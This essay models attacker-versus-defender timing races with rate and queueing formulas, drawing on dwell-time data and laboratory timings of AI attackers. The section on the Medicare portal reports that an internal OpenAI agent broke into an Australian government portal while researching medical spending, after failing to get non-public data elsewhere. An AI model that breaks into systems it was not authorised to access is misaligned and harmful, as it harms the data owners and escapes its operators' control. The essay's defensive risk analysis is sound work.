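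Real defenders may be most like the one in the fourth row. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found that long delays in fixing them were much more common than an exponential distribution implies. Fixing a flaw in published software is a different job from removing an intruder, so this is only indirect evidence about security teams.

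Attackers may also react to the defense. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyze an earlier race, in which an attacker searches for a weakness while the defender tries to find and fix it first. For a fixed amount of searching, they use the same two-rate formula. They then let the attacker see the defenses and choose how hard to search, which gives

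P = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

where m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses first and μ is the rate at which it repairs the damage after a successful attack. θ is higher when attacks are more valuable to the attacker, and lower when searching costs more. If mμ reaches θ, attacking no longer pays and P is zero.

Suppose this attacker wins 80 percent of the time and the defender quadruples m. The simple formula, which holds the attacker's effort fixed, predicts that the attacker's success rate will fall to 50 percent. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker searches 50 percent harder and wins 60 percent of the time. If the defender instead made m 25 times as large, the simple formula would predict a 14 percent success rate, but the model predicts that the attacker would give up. Ignoring the attacker's reaction can therefore make a defense look either better or worse than it is.

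What if defenders use AI too? If both sides become ten times faster, the attacker's chance stays at one in three. But there may be more races. Yun and colleagues modeled vulnerabilities that wait in a queue until somebody fixes or exploits them. When new vulnerabilities, attacks and fixes all came four times as fast, the typical number waiting did not change, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When the fixes did not speed up, successful attacks rose to 13.23. (The printed rates leave some vulnerabilities unaccounted for, but the fourfold rise follows from the scaling alone.)

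More attacks can also slow the defenders down. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models security staff who become worse at sorting urgent problems from minor ones as their backlog grows. Even if their sorting doesn't get worse, alerts waiting in a queue can delay the response. Suppose a team needs an hour per alert on average, and alerts arrive at random at an average rate of 0.8 per hour. In the standard queueing model, the average time from alert to finished response is 5 hours. With 15 percent more alerts, it is 12.5 hours. An intruder who needs 10 hours on average, and who sets off an alert at once, would then finish before the response 56 percent of the time, up from 33 percent.

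A fixed defender rate fails most seriously here, because the rate depends on what all the other attackers are doing. An event simulation of alerts and staff could model that dependence and would still be far simpler than a simulation of the network.

### What dwell times measure

The fullest recent data on how long attackers and defenders take come from Mandiant (2026), a security company owned by Google. Official statistics would be preferable to figures from a company that sells security services, but the British government survey that Murray and colleagues cite gives the share of businesses that had a breach or attack, not how long it took. Mandiant's data cover the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, so they probably underrepresent attacks that defenders stopped quickly by themselves.

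*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders were present for a median of 14 days before discovery (the "dwell time"), up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. The time between one criminal group breaking in and handing the access to a second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Kutscher gives a reason other than AI for the 22 seconds: the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. The figure also measures only one step of the intrusion. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

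In a ransomware case, the intruder's presence often ends when the gang demands payment, so dwell time measures how long it takes either side to finish first, not the defenders' average time. In the example race, AI cuts the average time until one side wins from 3.3 hours to 50 minutes, although the defenders have not improved. Murray and colleagues cite figures from Secureworks, another security company, showing that average ransomware dwell time fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to under 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought the likely cause was criminals hurrying to avoid detection.

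To separate the two rates, an analyst would need to know who ended each intrusion. Kutscher reports that 52 percent of victims first found the evidence themselves. The other 48 percent heard from someone else. That could have been the police or the attacker, and the two cases imply very different outcomes for the race.

The formula also assumes that the attacker and defender start at the same time. Mandiant estimates that, on average, attackers first exploited a flaw seven days before its fix was released. When that happens, defenders who wait for the fix are too late to prevent the first attack, however quickly they install it.

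The available laboratory timings of AI attackers are much shorter. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by four language models on the same vulnerable target, in which each model typically took about 30 seconds to exploit a first weakness. The paper warns against treating that as a general figure. The 30 seconds covers only the start of an attack, so it is little guide to how long an attacker would need to finish one in a well-defended company.

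### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI AI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

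| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of it | 92 |

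OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The government had made the breach public by 24 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to OpenAI's delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and Services Australia staff confirmed the vulnerability five days later. Faster disclosure would not have stopped this intrusion, which took place between about 4 and 5 in the morning. Against an attacker who needs an hour, even defenders who hear within a day on average lose 96 percent of the time. But disclosure affects how long other attackers can exploit the weakness. If OpenAI had sent its email on the day of the breach and Services Australia had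 still taken five days, staff would have confirmed the vulnerability 94 percent sooner. Majumdar and Chavan's model represents these two benefits with separate rates, one for preventing a compromise and one for ending it.

The case also shows how recent data can make defenders look faster than they are. An analyst who listed all known intrusions in early August would have missed this one, along with any others that nobody had yet discovered or disclosed. The intrusions that take longest to discover are the most likely to be missing from such a list.

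SaferAI's nine models would have left the breach out for a different reason. They cover people who misuse AI, and nobody appears to have told this agent to attack anything. A calculation that starts by counting malicious attackers would have put the risk of such a breach at zero, even if it modeled timing more accurately.

### An estimate or a range?

The published times do not support a single dynamic estimate. Attacker times range from about an hour in the Medicare case to an average of 17 hours from break-in to ransom demand, a figure from the security company Huntress that Murray and colleagues cite. A good security team is assumed to take 5 hours, and Mandiant's 14 days is used for a poor one, despite the problems with dwell time.

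| Attacker's average | Defenders average 5 hours | Defenders average 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 23% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 83% | 99.7% |

The attacker's chance of success could be anywhere from 23 percent to nearly 100 percent. The static model is hardly more precise. The range for its 0.50 step alone is 0.20 to 0.90, which would put the estimated harm anywhere from about $41 million to $184 million a year.

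*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 experts discussed such trade-offs. It says that adding time and the defenders' reactions to a risk model is feasible but greatly increases the number of quantities to estimate. Participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models. Their doubt applies strongly to agent-based simulations, which need rules for how each attacker and defender behaves. It applies less to the two-rate race, which replaces one poorly known probability with two times that people can at least try to measure.

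A company can measure its defenders' average response time by staging practice intrusions, then calculate how fast an attacker would have to be to win. If both sides' times are exponentially distributed, the attacker wins more than half the races when its average time is shorter than the defenders'. To hold an attacker who needs an average of one hour to a 10 percent chance of success, the defenders would need to average under 7 minutes. Few companies could do that if a person had to approve each response, so the company would have to decide whether to let software disconnect machines automatically. It could make that decision without knowing whether typical attackers need one hour or three, since even at three hours the defenders would have to average 20 minutes or less.
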